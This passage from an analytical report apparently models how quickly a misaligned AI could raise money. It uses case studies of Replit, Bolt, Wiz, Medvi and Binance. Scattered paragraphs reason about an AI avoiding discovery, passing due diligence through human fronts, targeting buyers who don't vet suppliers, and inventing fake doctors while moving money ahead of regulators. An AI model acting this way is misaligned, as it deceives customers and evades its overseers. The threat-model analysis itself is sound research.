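Masad gives much of the credit to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in June 2024. He had thought that a product like Agent might not be possible this decade (Albergotti 2025, *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs*). Replit had hoped that its data on how people write software would give its own models an advantage, but it dropped that plan once Anthropic's model did the job without the data. Masad had little reason to exaggerate, since crediting Anthropic's model meant admitting that competitors could buy it too.

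Several other things changed at Replit in the same year, though:

- **Staff.** Replit laid off 30 people in May 2024, just under 20% of its workforce, SiliconANGLE's *Cloud developer tools startup Replit lays off 20% of its workforce* (2024) reports. More people then left, and by January it had about 65 employees, half its earlier number. Masad had put the best of them on Agent.
- **Customers.** The Pragmatic Engineer reported at the time of the layoffs that Replit was turning from new programmers to office workers and large companies.
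- **Prices.** Replit began charging for Agent by use in late 2024.
- **The product itself.** Agent needed a great deal of engineering besides the model, and it relied on the hosting and databases that Replit had spent about eight years building.

Replit laid off staff and changed its target customers about four months before it released Agent, and revenue barely moved in that time. Those changes may still have helped it build Agent faster. The new prices must have raised revenue directly, but charging by use brings in money only if people want to use the product. The better model was probably necessary for Replit's growth, but we can't tell from revenue alone how much of the growth came from the model and how much came from the product Replit built around it.

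### Coding startups that took off together

StackBlitz, the company behind Bolt, came closer to a controlled test. It had sold browser-based programming tools since 2017, and by 2022 it had 2 million monthly users, most of whom paid nothing. Growth Unhinged's *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months* puts its ARR before Bolt at $0.7 million. StackBlitz's chief executive, Eric Simons, built a prototype of Bolt in February 2024, but Contrary Research reports that the company shelved it because the available models weren't good enough. In June, Simons got early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. StackBlitz returned to the prototype on 1 July and launched Bolt on 3 October.

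Bolt reached $4 million in ARR after four weeks and $20 million after two months, according to Sacra's *Cursor for non-developers*. StackBlitz already had the idea and the underlying technology in February, and the main thing it lacked was a model that could do the work. Simons calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet "the enabling technology" in Evil Martians' *bolt.new from StackBlitz*.

Sources disagree about StackBlitz's ARR before Bolt. AI Engineer's *Bolt.new* (2025), a write-up of a talk by Simons, gives it as $7.7 million, eleven times Growth Unhinged's figure. The lower figure fits better with a company that was close to shutting down, but even with the higher one, ARR would have grown much faster in Bolt's first two months than in the seven years before.

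If better models were a common cause, other companies should have taken off at around the same time, and they did:

| Company | Started | AI product launched | Annualised revenue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 2016 | September 2024 | $70 million in April 2025 |
| StackBlitz (Bolt) | 2017 | October 2024 | $20 million after two months |
| Codeium (Windsurf) | 2021 | November 2024 | $82 million in July 2025 |
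| Lovable | 2023 | November 2024 | $17 million after three months |

The companies began as much as seven years apart but launched these products within three months of one another. Bello and colleagues report that Replit, Windsurf and Cursor all used Claude's Sonnet models. Cognition began in January 2024 and made its coding agent Devin generally available that December. In September 2026 it announced a run rate of $1 billion (Cognition, 2026). That figure presumably includes Windsurf, which Cognition had bought.

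Masad made the same connection in *An AI coding company on how computers as we know it will change* (Albergotti, 2025), saying that "Cursor and others started really working" after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. But Cursor began its twelve-month climb from $1 million to $100 million around the end of 2023, about six months before the model's release, so some of its growth must have had another cause.

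The companies could also have been copying one another or benefiting from the same excitement about AI. Copying can't explain Bolt, because StackBlitz committed to it two months before Replit released Agent. Excitement probably helped sales, but people had been excited about AI since ChatGPT, and neither Replit nor StackBlitz had earned much from that excitement before Agent and Bolt.

A shared opportunity also doesn't explain why some companies did better than others. Bolt started faster than Lovable but was only at $40 million after five months, while Lovable passed $100 million after eight. Asplund reports in *Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding* that many of Bolt's early users were making personal projects and soon left, since they could easily switch to another product. Any developer could pay to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but very few built a business of this size.

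### What the timing implies for a new seller

A new seller is unlikely to match the fastest records unless it has an opening like these. Without one, even companies that later did very well grew much more slowly. Zoom took between four and five years from its launch to reach $100 million a year. Replit spent eight years getting to less than $3 million, and StackBlitz had almost run out of money after seven. A misaligned AI that started selling at an ordinary time in an ordinary market would be more like these companies in their early years than like Lovable in its first eight months.

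Arriving late also has disadvantages. Growth at both Replit and Lovable had slowed sharply within a year, and a seller entering their market at that point would have faced several well-known competitors.

However, openings in AI come much more often than pandemics. Masad told Albergotti that each leap in models lets the companies building on them make much better products. Price cuts can have a similar effect. *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026) describes a feature that lets Replit's subscribers do simple tasks without using up their allowance. Replit said the feature became possible because OpenAI had cut the price of one of its models by 80% three weeks earlier. An AI could prepare several products and wait for the right release or price cut, if it could pay for its computing and avoid discovery while it waited.

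An AI might also create its own opportunity. If it were much better at some valuable task than any model on sale, it could offer something that competitors couldn't buy from Anthropic or OpenAI. Replit and Bolt could never do that. But if the AI were a copy of a model that its developer already sold, competitors could rent the same abilities, and it would have to find a market they had missed.

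## Wiz: how large customers vet a new supplier

Lovable, Cursor and Bolt earned much of their early revenue from individuals, who can buy a subscription by card in a few minutes. Wiz, which makes cloud security software, sold to large corporations first. Asplund estimates that Wiz had about 260 customers paying an average of $384,000 a year when it reached $100 million of ARR. Cursor needed about 360,000 customers, paying an average of $276 a year, to reach the same ARR.

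A company about to spend $384,000 a year usually runs security, legal and financial checks on the seller first, a process called **vendor due diligence**. Several of these checks require things a misaligned AI would lack, such as known owners and a track record, so they are one of the better reasons to expect an AI to grow more slowly than the fastest-growing companies did.

According to Wiz's *$100M ARR in 18 months*, the company passed $1 million of ARR in February 2021 and $100 million around July 2022, about two and a half years after it started in early 2020. At $384,000 of ARR per customer, Wiz would have needed three customers to reach $1 million, and must then have signed about 14 more a month to reach $100 million.

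### What the founders started with

Wiz's four founders had already built and sold a security company together. Lev-Ram's *Inside the cybersecurity boom, strong team, and bold gamble* (2025) traces their partnership to Israeli military service, where all four served in the cyber unit 8200. In 2012 they founded Adallom, which monitored how companies' staff used online software, and three years later they sold it to Microsoft for $320 million. They stayed for five years, during which Microsoft's cloud security business grew from nothing to $1.5 billion. *Cloud Captains*, a profile by Index Ventures, one of Wiz's investors, says the job let them watch some of the world's biggest companies move to the cloud.

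The founders also had money early. Gili Raanan had backed Adallom while at the venture firm Sequoia. His own fund, Cyberstarts, put $6 million into Wiz, according to Sourcery's *Google Completes $32B Wiz Acquisition*, and Wiz raised another $100 million in 2020. By August 2022 it had raised over $620 million, NoCamels reports, or about six times its ARR. Forbes (2023) describes a plan to hire fast, raise vast sums and approach the largest companies first. Wiz's staff grew from 40 at the start of 2021 to more than 400 in the summer of 2022. That is about $250,000 of ARR per employee, roughly a ninth of Lovable's figure when it had the same ARR.

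Investors supplied introductions as well as money. In autumn 2020, Shardul Shah of Index Ventures introduced the founders to Stephen Ward, then Home Depot's chief information security officer. Ward told them that their first product, which secured only cloud networks, was a bad idea. He wanted one tool that could replace several he was paying for. The founders came back with Wiz, and Home Depot bought it, although Ward told Lev-Ram that the company didn't often buy technology so early. He later invested in Wiz himself. An unknown seller would have struggled to get that first meeting with Ward, and without it the founders might have spent much longer on the wrong product.

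Assaf Rappaport, Wiz's chief executive, kept asking for more introductions. Wiz had a list of 100 companies it wanted as customers. The foundation of Howard Schultz, the former head of Starbucks, had invested in Wiz, and Rappaport gave him the names of ten chief executives to contact.

In June 2024, *The Gili Ra'anan model*, an investigation by the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, reported that Cyberstarts gave security chiefs a small share of its profits for advising its startups. Recipients told the newspaper they understood that buying the startups' products would also count in their favour. Raanan denied this, saying that no security chief had ever received compensation for a purchase. Cyberstarts suspended the payments two weeks later, according to Calcalist's *Gili Raanan's Sunrise payments model suspended as CISOs question ethics*.

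The customers Wiz named publicly in 2022 included Colgate-Palmolive and Chipotle, and Calcalist's reports link the security chiefs of both companies to the programme. This overlap is weak evidence of improper influence, because Cyberstarts asked its advisers what they needed and its startups then built it, so the advisers would have been likely customers anyway. The programme also can't explain most of Wiz's growth. Several sources told Calcalist that Raanan promised new startups about $2 million of first-year revenue, which is 2% of $100 million. But those first sales are the hardest for a new company to make, and they help persuade later buyers.

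### The purchase, step by step

US banking regulators describe the checks in detail in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*. It applies to banks, which are probably stricter than most buyers. The table lists the steps in a typical order, though buyers often run several at once.

| Step | What the buyer wants to know | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | How the supplier protects data, limits access and reports breaches | Someone to answer for the company |
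| SOC 2 report | Whether an outside auditor found the security measures working | An accounting firm's opinion and a statement by management |
| Penetration test | Whether testers hired to attack the product could break in | A working product and, usually, an outside testing firm |
| Insurance | Whether a policy would cover losses from a breach or fraud | An entity that an insurer will cover |
| Proof of ownership | Who owns the supplier, and whether it may legally do the work | A registered entity with named owners |
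| Sanctions check | Whether the supplier or its owners are under government sanctions | The same entity and owners |
| Contract | Who pays if something goes wrong, and how either side can leave | An entity that can be sued and a person authorised to sign |
| Payment set-up | Where to send the money | Tax details and a bank account in the supplier's name |

Banks also look at a supplier's accounts, its previous experience and the backgrounds of its key staff. A capable AI could do most of the work in the first three steps, such as writing the answers and fixing the flaws that testers found. From the insurance step onwards, the AI would need a registered company and real people willing to own it and sign on its behalf.

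The SOC 2 report (short for System and Organization Controls) probably takes the longest to prepare. It gives an accounting firm's opinion on a supplier's controls, the procedures that keep data safe and the service running. Suppose Quillbrook, the invented invoice-reading company, has a rule that departing employees lose access to customer data within one day. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that a suitable rule existed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also checks whether Quillbrook followed the rule throughout an observation period, for example by checking when a sample of former employees lost access.

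The usual observation period is three to twelve months, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Should the Scope Period Be for My SOC 2 Type 2*, and some customers' contracts require a full twelve. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards, has no minimum but suggests at least six months, according to *What Should You Consider When Determining SOC Report Testing Period* by the accounting firm Schneider Downs. The firm's *What are a few of the most common misconceptions about SOC 2* warns that a supplier would struggle to find a reputable auditor who would accept one month. Some reports do cover short periods, such as the Type II report of the travel company ATPI (2025), which covers December 2024 to February 2025.

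Being more capable would not shorten this period. An AI that wrote its product in a weekend would still have to run it for about three months before an auditor could report on how its controls had worked.

The regulators don't say how long the whole process usually takes, but a claim by Wiz allows a rough estimate. In an article promoting its online marketplace, Microsoft (2024) quotes a Wiz manager who says selling through the marketplace cut the last part of a deal "from weeks to a few days". The article puts the overall saving at up to 20% of the sales cycle. If the marketplace saved two to four weeks, a full sale without it took at least 10 to 20 weeks, including the time spent persuading the customer.

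Buyers can make exceptions for new suppliers. The regulators accept that a young company may not have a long history, and suggest that a bank could look for other information, add safeguards or choose someone else. Wiz must have benefited from this flexibility. Its first customers were starting to use the product in late 2020, according to *Wiz Hits $100M ARR in Just 18 Months* (Wardi, 2022). The founders had changed what they were building only months earlier, so Wiz can't have shown those customers a twelve-month audit of it. The purchase wasn't low-risk either, because Wiz scans a customer's entire cloud. The founders' record and well-known investors probably made up for the missing history, and an AI starting from nothing would have neither.

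### Software that arrives before approval

Employees often start using software before their employer has vetted the supplier. Fabian Hedin, Lovable's co-founder, told a conference in September 2026 that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use Lovable because their staff discovered it for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Lovable says two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use it*). By the time these employers contact Lovable, their staff have built thousands of apps, and the employers want advice on managing them. Lovable helps them decide who may build what and which data each app can reach. Hedin has an interest in making Lovable sound popular, and a company could count as a user even if only a few of its staff had tried it. Lovable's admission that customers' security teams sometimes worry, "rightfully so", about what their colleagues have built is more credible, because it does not flatter the company.

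An employer may not find out that an employee is using an unapproved tool until something goes wrong. Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes* describes an advisory firm's allegation that an employee recorded confidential client meetings with an unapproved AI note-taking app before leaving for a competitor. If the allegation is true, the app's maker gained access to sensitive conversations without being vetted by the firm.

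This route brings in much less money per company. At $20 a month, 1,600 employees would have to subscribe to match one average Wiz contract. To earn more, the seller usually needs a company-wide agreement, which means facing the formal checks after all. By then the seller is in a stronger position, because the buyer's staff already depend on the product. Employers can also close this route, and many large companies have done so by blocking unapproved coding tools.

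An emergency can speed up a formal purchase too. In 2021, a flaw called Log4Shell left a large share of the world's servers open to attack. Scott Piper, who worked in security at another company, would normally have compared several products before buying, but according to Index Ventures, he decided there was no time and chose Wiz. His employer may still have done its legal and security checks, and Wiz was already well known.

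Cloud marketplaces shorten purchases more routinely. A customer that has committed to spending a certain amount with Amazon or Microsoft can count a purchase of Wiz towards that amount and pay for it on the same bill. Wiz (2023) announced that its sales through Amazon's marketplace had passed $100 million within months, and the company later said the total had passed $1 billion in just over four years. IT Channel Oxygen notes that Amazon has not validated Wiz's figures. By 2024, Wiz was billing more than 70% of its business through marketplaces, which are also the source of nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

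But a marketplace mainly simplifies the contract and payment steps. By Microsoft's figure of up to 20%, at least 80% of the sales cycle remained. Almost all of Wiz's deals also involved a reseller, and the Wiz manager valued resellers partly because they personally knew the decision-makers. An unknown seller could list its product on a marketplace and still have nobody to recommend it.

### The dispute over Delve's reports

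The checks also depend on the supplier's documents being accurate. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits and similar certifications. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused it of helping to produce largely fake audits. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accusation is that auditors' conclusions were written before the observation periods ended, and that controls were marked as effective without evidence. If this is true, hundreds of companies may have shown customers reports that didn't reflect their real security.

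Delve denies this. It says it does not issue the reports, independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and the allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo. Templates could explain that similarity, but not a conclusion written before the auditor had any evidence, so the dates of the reports matter more than their wording.

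The main accusations against Delve remain disputed, but customers and backers have already distanced themselves from the company. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Lovable, which DeepDelver's *Delve* lists as a client, moved to a competing service, as did several others. That doesn't show that Lovable's own security was poor or that it knew of any problem. Infinity Compliance reports that Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed it from its startup directory and that the two parted ways. WeMoral mentions a class action. The AICPA, in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page, says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it doesn't name.

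Buyers had been accepting these reports, whether or not they are true, until an outsider published a leak. Clarence Chio, who runs a company that checks suppliers, argues that buyers treat a SOC 2 report as permission to stop checking. Chio would benefit if they checked more carefully, but the episode is consistent with the argument.

The dispute is about evidence of security, and the companies that used Delve were real businesses with known founders. We therefore can't infer much from it about how easily a seller with no legal identity could pass the other checks.

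### How far the checks would slow an AI

Due diligence is good at identifying suppliers that have no insurance, no registered owner or obvious security flaws, but much worse at finding problems that nobody thought to ask about. A questionnaire records what the supplier chooses to report, and a sanctions check finds only people already on a list. An auditor tests controls that the supplier selected. Linford & Co's *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports* explains that the criteria are fixed, but each organisation can meet them with different controls.

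None of the usual checks is designed to find out whether an AI makes a supplier's decisions. A company with real owners, sound security and a useful product might pass every check even if its owners did whatever an AI told them. The AI would then depend on those people, who could take the money or go to the police.

The checks would mostly delay an AI's first large sale. In the 18 months Wiz took to reach $100 million in ARR, its ARR doubled about every 2.7 months. A single sale seems to have taken at least as long as each doubling, but Wiz could pursue many customers at once. It hired hundreds of people during that time, whereas an AI with enough computing power could run more copies of itself to answer questionnaires and prepare documents.

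Most companies that sell this way have grown more slowly than Wiz. Abridge, whose AI writes medical records from doctors' conversations with patients, grew from $6 million to more than $100 million in about 30 months, doubling roughly every 7 months (Ustinov, 2026, *Reaching $100M in Revenue As AI Sales-Led B2B*). Ustinov, a startup founder who looked at 17 fast-growing AI companies, also observes that one well-known customer makes the next feel safer about buying. An AI would have to win that first customer without a contact like Stephen Ward, so if it wanted money quickly, it would probably do better to sell to people who don't check their suppliers.

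## Medvi: $401 million in sales with two employees

Medvi sells weight-loss drugs online to consumers, who rarely investigate a seller the way a large company would. In November 2025, more than a year after Medvi opened, a customer suing one of its partners complained that there was "no publicly available information regarding its ownership or management", according to Keeler's *The MEDVi Files* (2026). By the end of that year, Medvi had about 250,000 customers.

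Medvi's owner, Matthew Gallagher, became widely known when The New York Times profiled him on 2 April 2026. PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* (2026) summarises the profile. Gallagher started Medvi at his home in Los Angeles in September 2024 with $20,000, no employees and more than a dozen AI tools. In 2025 the company had $401 million in sales and a net profit margin of 16.2%, or about $65 million in profit. Its only employees were Gallagher and his brother Elliot, who joined in April 2025. It had no outside investors.

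Medvi had 300 customers in its first month and gained 1,000 more in its second, according to eWeek's *Man Turns $20K and AI Tools Into a $1.8B Telehealth Business*. To reach 250,000 by the end of 2025, its customer count had to double about every 1.8 months, the same pace as Cursor's revenue on its way to $100 million. Gallagher called Medvi "the fastest-growing company in history" in a post that Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* treats with suspicion. Medvi's sales would have grown 4.5-fold in a year if they had reached the $1.8 billion projected for 2026, well short of the 23-fold growth in Moderna's revenue in 2021, which started from a larger base.

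### Checking the sales figures

Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, reports that the Times said Medvi had let it see financial records to verify revenue and profit. That is more checking than most startups' announcements get, but it was not an audit. Some readers doubted the figures, including a search-marketing specialist who thought Medvi's website had too few visitors to support them.

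A lawsuit provides some independent evidence of Medvi's sales. The Offer, a Canadian marketing firm, began sending customers to Medvi in September 2024 for a fee per customer, and later sued over unpaid invoices. It says the arrangement brought Medvi "tens of millions of dollars" a month. The Offer had a reason to exaggerate its importance, but the claim fits Medvi's average of $33 million a month in 2025. The arrangement ended in early September 2025, so if the claim is accurate, Medvi passed $100 million in annualised sales within about a year of its launch.

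The $401 million presumably includes money that Medvi passed on to doctors and pharmacies. If so, Medvi's sales net of those payments would be much smaller.

Medvi does not appear to have published its 2026 sales, so it is unclear whether they came near $1.8 billion. Telecare Aware (2026), a news site covering telehealth, interprets the projection as a run rate, which would mean Medvi was selling about $150 million a month in the spring. At the 2025 average of $1,600 per customer, $1.8 billion would require 1.1 million customers. Medvi claimed on its homepage in April to have more than 500,000 patients, but that figure may include everyone who had ever signed up.

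### Demand for cheap weight-loss drugs

Most of Medvi's business was in GLP-1s, drugs that reduce appetite by imitating a gut hormone. The best known are semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Wegovy and Ozempic, and tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly sells as Zepbound and Mounjaro. Medvi sold compounded versions, which pharmacies make themselves and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve.

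US law generally bars pharmacies from copying approved drugs but makes an exception during shortages. Telehealth companies, which arrange medical care online, used this exception to sell semaglutide, usually for much less than the branded drugs (Bloomberg Government's *Novo’s GLP-1 Patent Suit Against Hims Takes Aim at Compounding* (2026)). Medvi launched while both drugs were still in shortage, so it had many eager buyers and could legally undercut the manufacturers.

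The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, before Medvi made most of its sales. Many sellers then added ingredients such as vitamin B12 and argued the result was no longer a copy. On 1 April 2026, the FDA said such a mixture could still be a copy unless the prescriber documented that the change made a significant difference for the patient.

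*Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation of a Sleazy* quotes Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and hospital executive, who blamed "regulatory lag and consumer desperation" in an interview with Dupré. This explains the size of the market better than it explains Medvi's share of it. At least a dozen nearly identical storefronts used the same supplier as Medvi, and anyone could pay for the same AI tools. Keeler concludes from the court papers that Medvi was probably the largest of these storefronts. The most likely reason is its aggressive advertising, some of which was deceptive.

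### Invented doctors and patients

In May 2025, eight months after Medvi's launch, the technology site Futurism reported that Medvi's website showed fake patients. One, "Michael P", had supposedly lost 48 pounds with Medvi's help. The photographs were of a Reddit user who had lost weight in the 2010s after giving up alcohol, and someone had apparently used AI to change his face. A doctor whom Medvi listed as a partner told Futurism that he had nothing to do with the company.

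Gallagher acknowledged the altered photographs to the Times, which reported that he had since replaced them with pictures of real customers. But Dupré found an archived version of the site from March 2026 that again featured Michael P and two other patients from the original set, under the same names but with photographs of what looked like different people. Some of the images had signs of AI generation, such as fingers that merged with a phone.

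Buntz searched Meta's ad library the day after the profile and found more than 5,000 active ads mentioning Medvi. Many ran under the names of apparently invented doctors, including "Professor Albust Dongledore". Moneywise (2026) mentions an allegation that more than 800 Facebook accounts for fake doctors were promoting Medvi's drugs.

Gallagher blamed affiliates, outside marketers who earn a fee for each customer they bring in. He told Business Insider that they accounted for "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising, and that Medvi tried to remove any undisclosed AI doctors it found. The number of active advertisements fell to about 2,800 after Business Insider asked about them. *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* (Dupré, 2026) examines a statement in which Medvi said it had only "recently become aware" of the problem. That is hard to believe,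 because Medvi's website already had a disclaimer saying that people in its advertisements might be "AI portraying doctors".

### The FDA's letter and the lawsuits

On 20 February 2026, six weeks before the profile, the FDA sent Medvi a warning letter. The FDA said that claims such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" falsely implied that it had approved or evaluated Medvi's products, and that the site falsely suggested Medvi compounded the drugs itself. It threatened seizure or a court injunction if Medvi did not fix the violations. A warning letter contains a regulator's allegations, which no court has tested.

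The FDA sent 30 such letters that day, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*. Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among the recipients.

Gallagher replied that his company had "never received a letter from the FDA". He said the site in question, medvi.io, belonged to an affiliate, and that Medvi's own site was medvi.org. But the FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi". Dupré also notes that medvi.io had earlier told visitors to write to an address at medvi.org, and that medvi.org had shown the same Medvi-branded bottles in December 2025. Medvi didn't answer when Dupré asked who the affiliate was or when it had taken over the site.

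Medvi was also involved in several lawsuits:

| Case | Filed | Complaint | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siuksta v. MEDVi | May 2025 | Unwanted text messages | Medvi never responded; Siuksta withdrew the case |
| Starling v. MEDVi | Late 2025 | Unwanted text messages | Medvi denied sending unlawful texts |
| Day v. OpenLoop | November 2025 | Tirzepatide tablets with no proven effect | Medvi not a defendant |
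| The Offer v. MEDVi | December 2025 | $1.06 million in unpaid invoices | Judge let The Offer secure its claim against the assets of Medvi and Gallagher |
| James v. Medvi | March 2026 | Spam emails from affiliates | Pending |

The spam case could be the most expensive. James seeks $1,000 per email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. That would come to at least $100 million, more than Medvi's profit for 2025.

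The tablets are a more serious matter for patients. Darby Day, who bought them through Medvi, is suing OpenLoop, one of Medvi's main partners, and Triad Rx, the pharmacy that made them. Day's lawyers argue that digestive enzymes destroy tirzepatide before it can reach the blood. Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1* reports that the defendants have asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that compounding is legal, which does not address whether the tablets work.

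None of the open cases appears to have produced a verdict by December 2026, but regulators have continued to act against telehealth companies. In June, the FDA published another 25 warning letters to them (Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026)). In November, five states joined a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, against Medvi's much larger competitor Hims & Hers. FTC (2026) describes allegations that Hims & Hers shared customers' sensitive health information, and does not accuse Medvi.

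For an AI willing to deceive people, how soon regulators act matters more than the penalties they impose. The FDA sent its letter 17 months after Medvi launched, when the company had already taken in more than $400 million. A misaligned AI could invent doctors and patients just as easily and move its money before a regulator acted.

### Who did the work

Medvi kept the customer-facing side of the business and paid other companies to do most of the rest. The profile gives this division of labour:

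| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Website code and text | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, plus contract engineers |
| Images and videos for advertisements | Midjourney and Runway |
| Customer service | A chatbot, ElevenLabs' voice software and account managers |
| Buying advertisements and finding customers | Outside agencies and affiliates |
| Seeing patients and prescribing | Clinicians working through CareValidate and OpenLoop |
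| Preparing and shipping drugs | Pharmacies working through the same two firms |
| Regulatory compliance | CareValidate and OpenLoop |

The AI tools did work that a startup would normally hire people to do, but they needed supervision. The chatbot made up drug prices, which Gallagher honoured, and described products Medvi didn't sell. When a website update broke the checkout page, Gallagher had to run home from a hike to fix it.

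The partners did the work that required licences, pharmacies and medical staff. In a marketing guide that Day's lawyers submitted as evidence, OpenLoop offers new telehealth brands clinicians, pharmacies, payment processing and suggested page layouts. OpenLoop described its role more narrowly to the court, saying that it supplied software and administrative support, while independent clinicians made the medical decisions and Medvi controlled what customers saw.

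Affiliates may also have contributed more than Gallagher's figure of 30%. The Offer's claim of "tens of millions" a month means at least $20 million, or 60% of Medvi's average monthly sales in 2025. If the claim is accurate, this one firm brought in more than half of Medvi's sales for at least part of the year.

None of the companies has published how many people worked on Medvi's orders, but a comparison with Hims & Hers gives a rough estimate. According to PYMNTS, Hims & Hers had 2,442 employees and revenue of $2.4 billion in 2025, or about $980,000 per employee. At that rate, Medvi's sales would have required about 410 people. If each worked 1,800 hours a year, that would be about three hours of work per customer. The estimate is too high if AI saved Medvi a lot of labour, and too low if Hims & Hers also relied heavily on outside workers.

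Adding up the individual tasks gives a lower figure. If a clinician spends 10 minutes on each new patient, and pharmacy staff spend 10 minutes on each of the five parcels that patient receives, each customer takes one hour of work. That is about 140 people working full-time for a year, not counting engineers, account managers or marketers. These times are guesses, and the medical check may have been shorter. eMarketer's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* (2026) mentions records of patients manipulating their intake forms to get prescriptions.

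Medvi's sales were $200 million per employee, while Lovable had ARR of $2.2 million per employee when its ARR reached $100 million. But if 140 to 410 people did Medvi's work, its sales per worker were between $1 million and $2.9 million, which is not remarkable. Medvi could keep its headcount at two because headcount includes only direct employees, and it bought other people's labour as a service.

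An AI could run a company this way with no employees, but it would still need many people at other firms to work with it. Some of those firms would also want a person they could hold responsible. Gallagher had to personally guarantee Medvi's payments to The Offer, so the judge's order covered his assets as well as the company's.

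## Binance: fast growth without a settled legal home

Binance, a website for trading cryptocurrencies, grew faster than Medvi. It also kept the locations of its offices and servers secret, whereas Medvi was a registered US company that a court could find. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, claimed a profit of $200 million for its second quarter in business. If that is even roughly right, Binance passed $100 million in annual profit sooner after its launch than Lovable passed $100 million in annual revenue.

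### From token sale to largest exchange

Zhao settled on the project on 14 June 2017, according to the white paper Binance published to sell its own cryptocurrency. The exchange opened on 14 July. It could open so quickly because Zhao already ran BijieTech, which supplied software to more than 30 other exchanges and had revenue of $5.3 million in its first year. All six people named as Binance's team came from BijieTech. A capable AI might be able to write that software quickly too, so the software is a less important part of the head start than the team's industry contacts.

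Binance raised its first money through an initial coin offering, in which a company sells digital tokens instead of shares. It created 200 million tokens, called BNB, and offered half of them to the public. Buyers could use BNB to pay Binance's trading fees at a 50% discount in the first year. Binance planned to spend half of the proceeds on marketing and 35% on the platform and its staff.

Binance has always said that the sale raised $15 million, but Forbes found in 2023 that it raised less than $5 million, according to Forkast. Public buyers received only about 10.8 million BNB, and another 20 million went to angel investors, wealthy people who back companies early, according to crypto.news' *Binance’s 2017 ICO flopped, exchange reportedly raised $5m*. At $15 million per 100 million tokens, those 30.8 million would have been worth about $4.6 million, which fits the Forbes finding. If the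 lower figure is right, Binance's growth is more impressive, because the company started with less money than Lovable did.

Binance became the largest crypto exchange by trading volume in about 165 days, by late December 2017, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China’s crackdown helped Binance become the world’s largest cryptocurrency exchange*. It had 8 million users by March 2018 and 10 million by July.

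Much of this growth had causes outside the company. The total value of cryptocurrencies was rising towards a peak of $829 billion on 7 January 2018, and people who had never traded them wanted to start. China also shut down its domestic exchanges in September 2017. Zhao moved Binance's headquarters and servers to Tokyo, and says his Chinese competitors lost time adapting to the new rules. But Binance also charged less than most exchanges, and traders considered its systems among the most reliable.

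### Checking the profit

The $200 million figure comes from a March 2018 Bloomberg article, which Financial Advisor republished as *Crypto's Billionaire Trading King Has Suddenly Run Into Problems*. Zhao refused to show Bloomberg any financial statements, and Binance had no regulator to audit its trading volume.

His later figures conflict. In July 2018, he told Bloomberg that revenue for the first half of the year was about $300 million (*World’s Largest Crypto Exchange Eyes $1 Billion Profit Amid Rout*, 2018). A few months later, the South China Morning Post reported that Binance claimed a profit of $350 million for the same six months. Investment gains can push a company's profit above its revenue, but cryptocurrency prices were falling at the time.

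Trading volume gives a rough check on Zhao's two figures. Binance said customers traded an average of $1.5 billion a day in the first half of 2018, or about $270 billion in total. The buyer and the seller each paid a standard fee of 0.1%, so Binance would have collected about $540 million at full price, or $270 million if everyone had used the 50% BNB discount. Both of his figures are therefore plausible on their own, though this check relies on Binance's own volume figures and ignores the extra discounts for its largest customers.

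Binance would rank among the fastest growers even if its profit was much smaller than Zhao claimed. A profit of $25 million in its second quarter, an eighth of his figure, would have been equivalent to $100 million a year. That quarter ended about six months after the launch, so Binance would still have reached that rate sooner than Lovable did.

But by late March 2018, daily trading on Binance had fallen more than 80% from its peak. The Block's *Mapping out Binance* (2019) estimates Binance's 2018 profit at $446 million. If Binance really made $350 million of that by June, it made only about $48 million a quarter in the second half.

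Binance said it had more than 300 employees by early 2019, although The Block found only about 40 whom the company had publicly named. Based on Binance's figure, it made roughly $1.5 million of profit per employee, which is very high for a company of that size.

### Growing without a bank account or a headquarters

Binance had a legal identity of a sort, but no country's regulator supervised the whole business. In its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that enforces rules against money laundering, names three companies that ran the exchange, all ultimately owned by Zhao, and mentions others.

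This would have stopped most companies early on, because a business usually needs a bank account before customers can pay it, and banks ask who owns the business and where it operates. Binance's customers deposited cryptocurrency instead, and the exchange took its fees from their trades. In March 2018, when it claimed to be making hundreds of millions of dollars, it still had no bank account. When it had to pay staff or suppliers, it exchanged cryptocurrency for ordinary money through other exchanges.

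Binance therefore avoided banks only by relying on other companies that used them. Most of its early customers must have bought their first bitcoin somewhere that accepted dollars, yen or euros. This was easy in 2017 because other exchanges already sold bitcoin for ordinary currency, and fewer of them let people trade one cryptocurrency for another.

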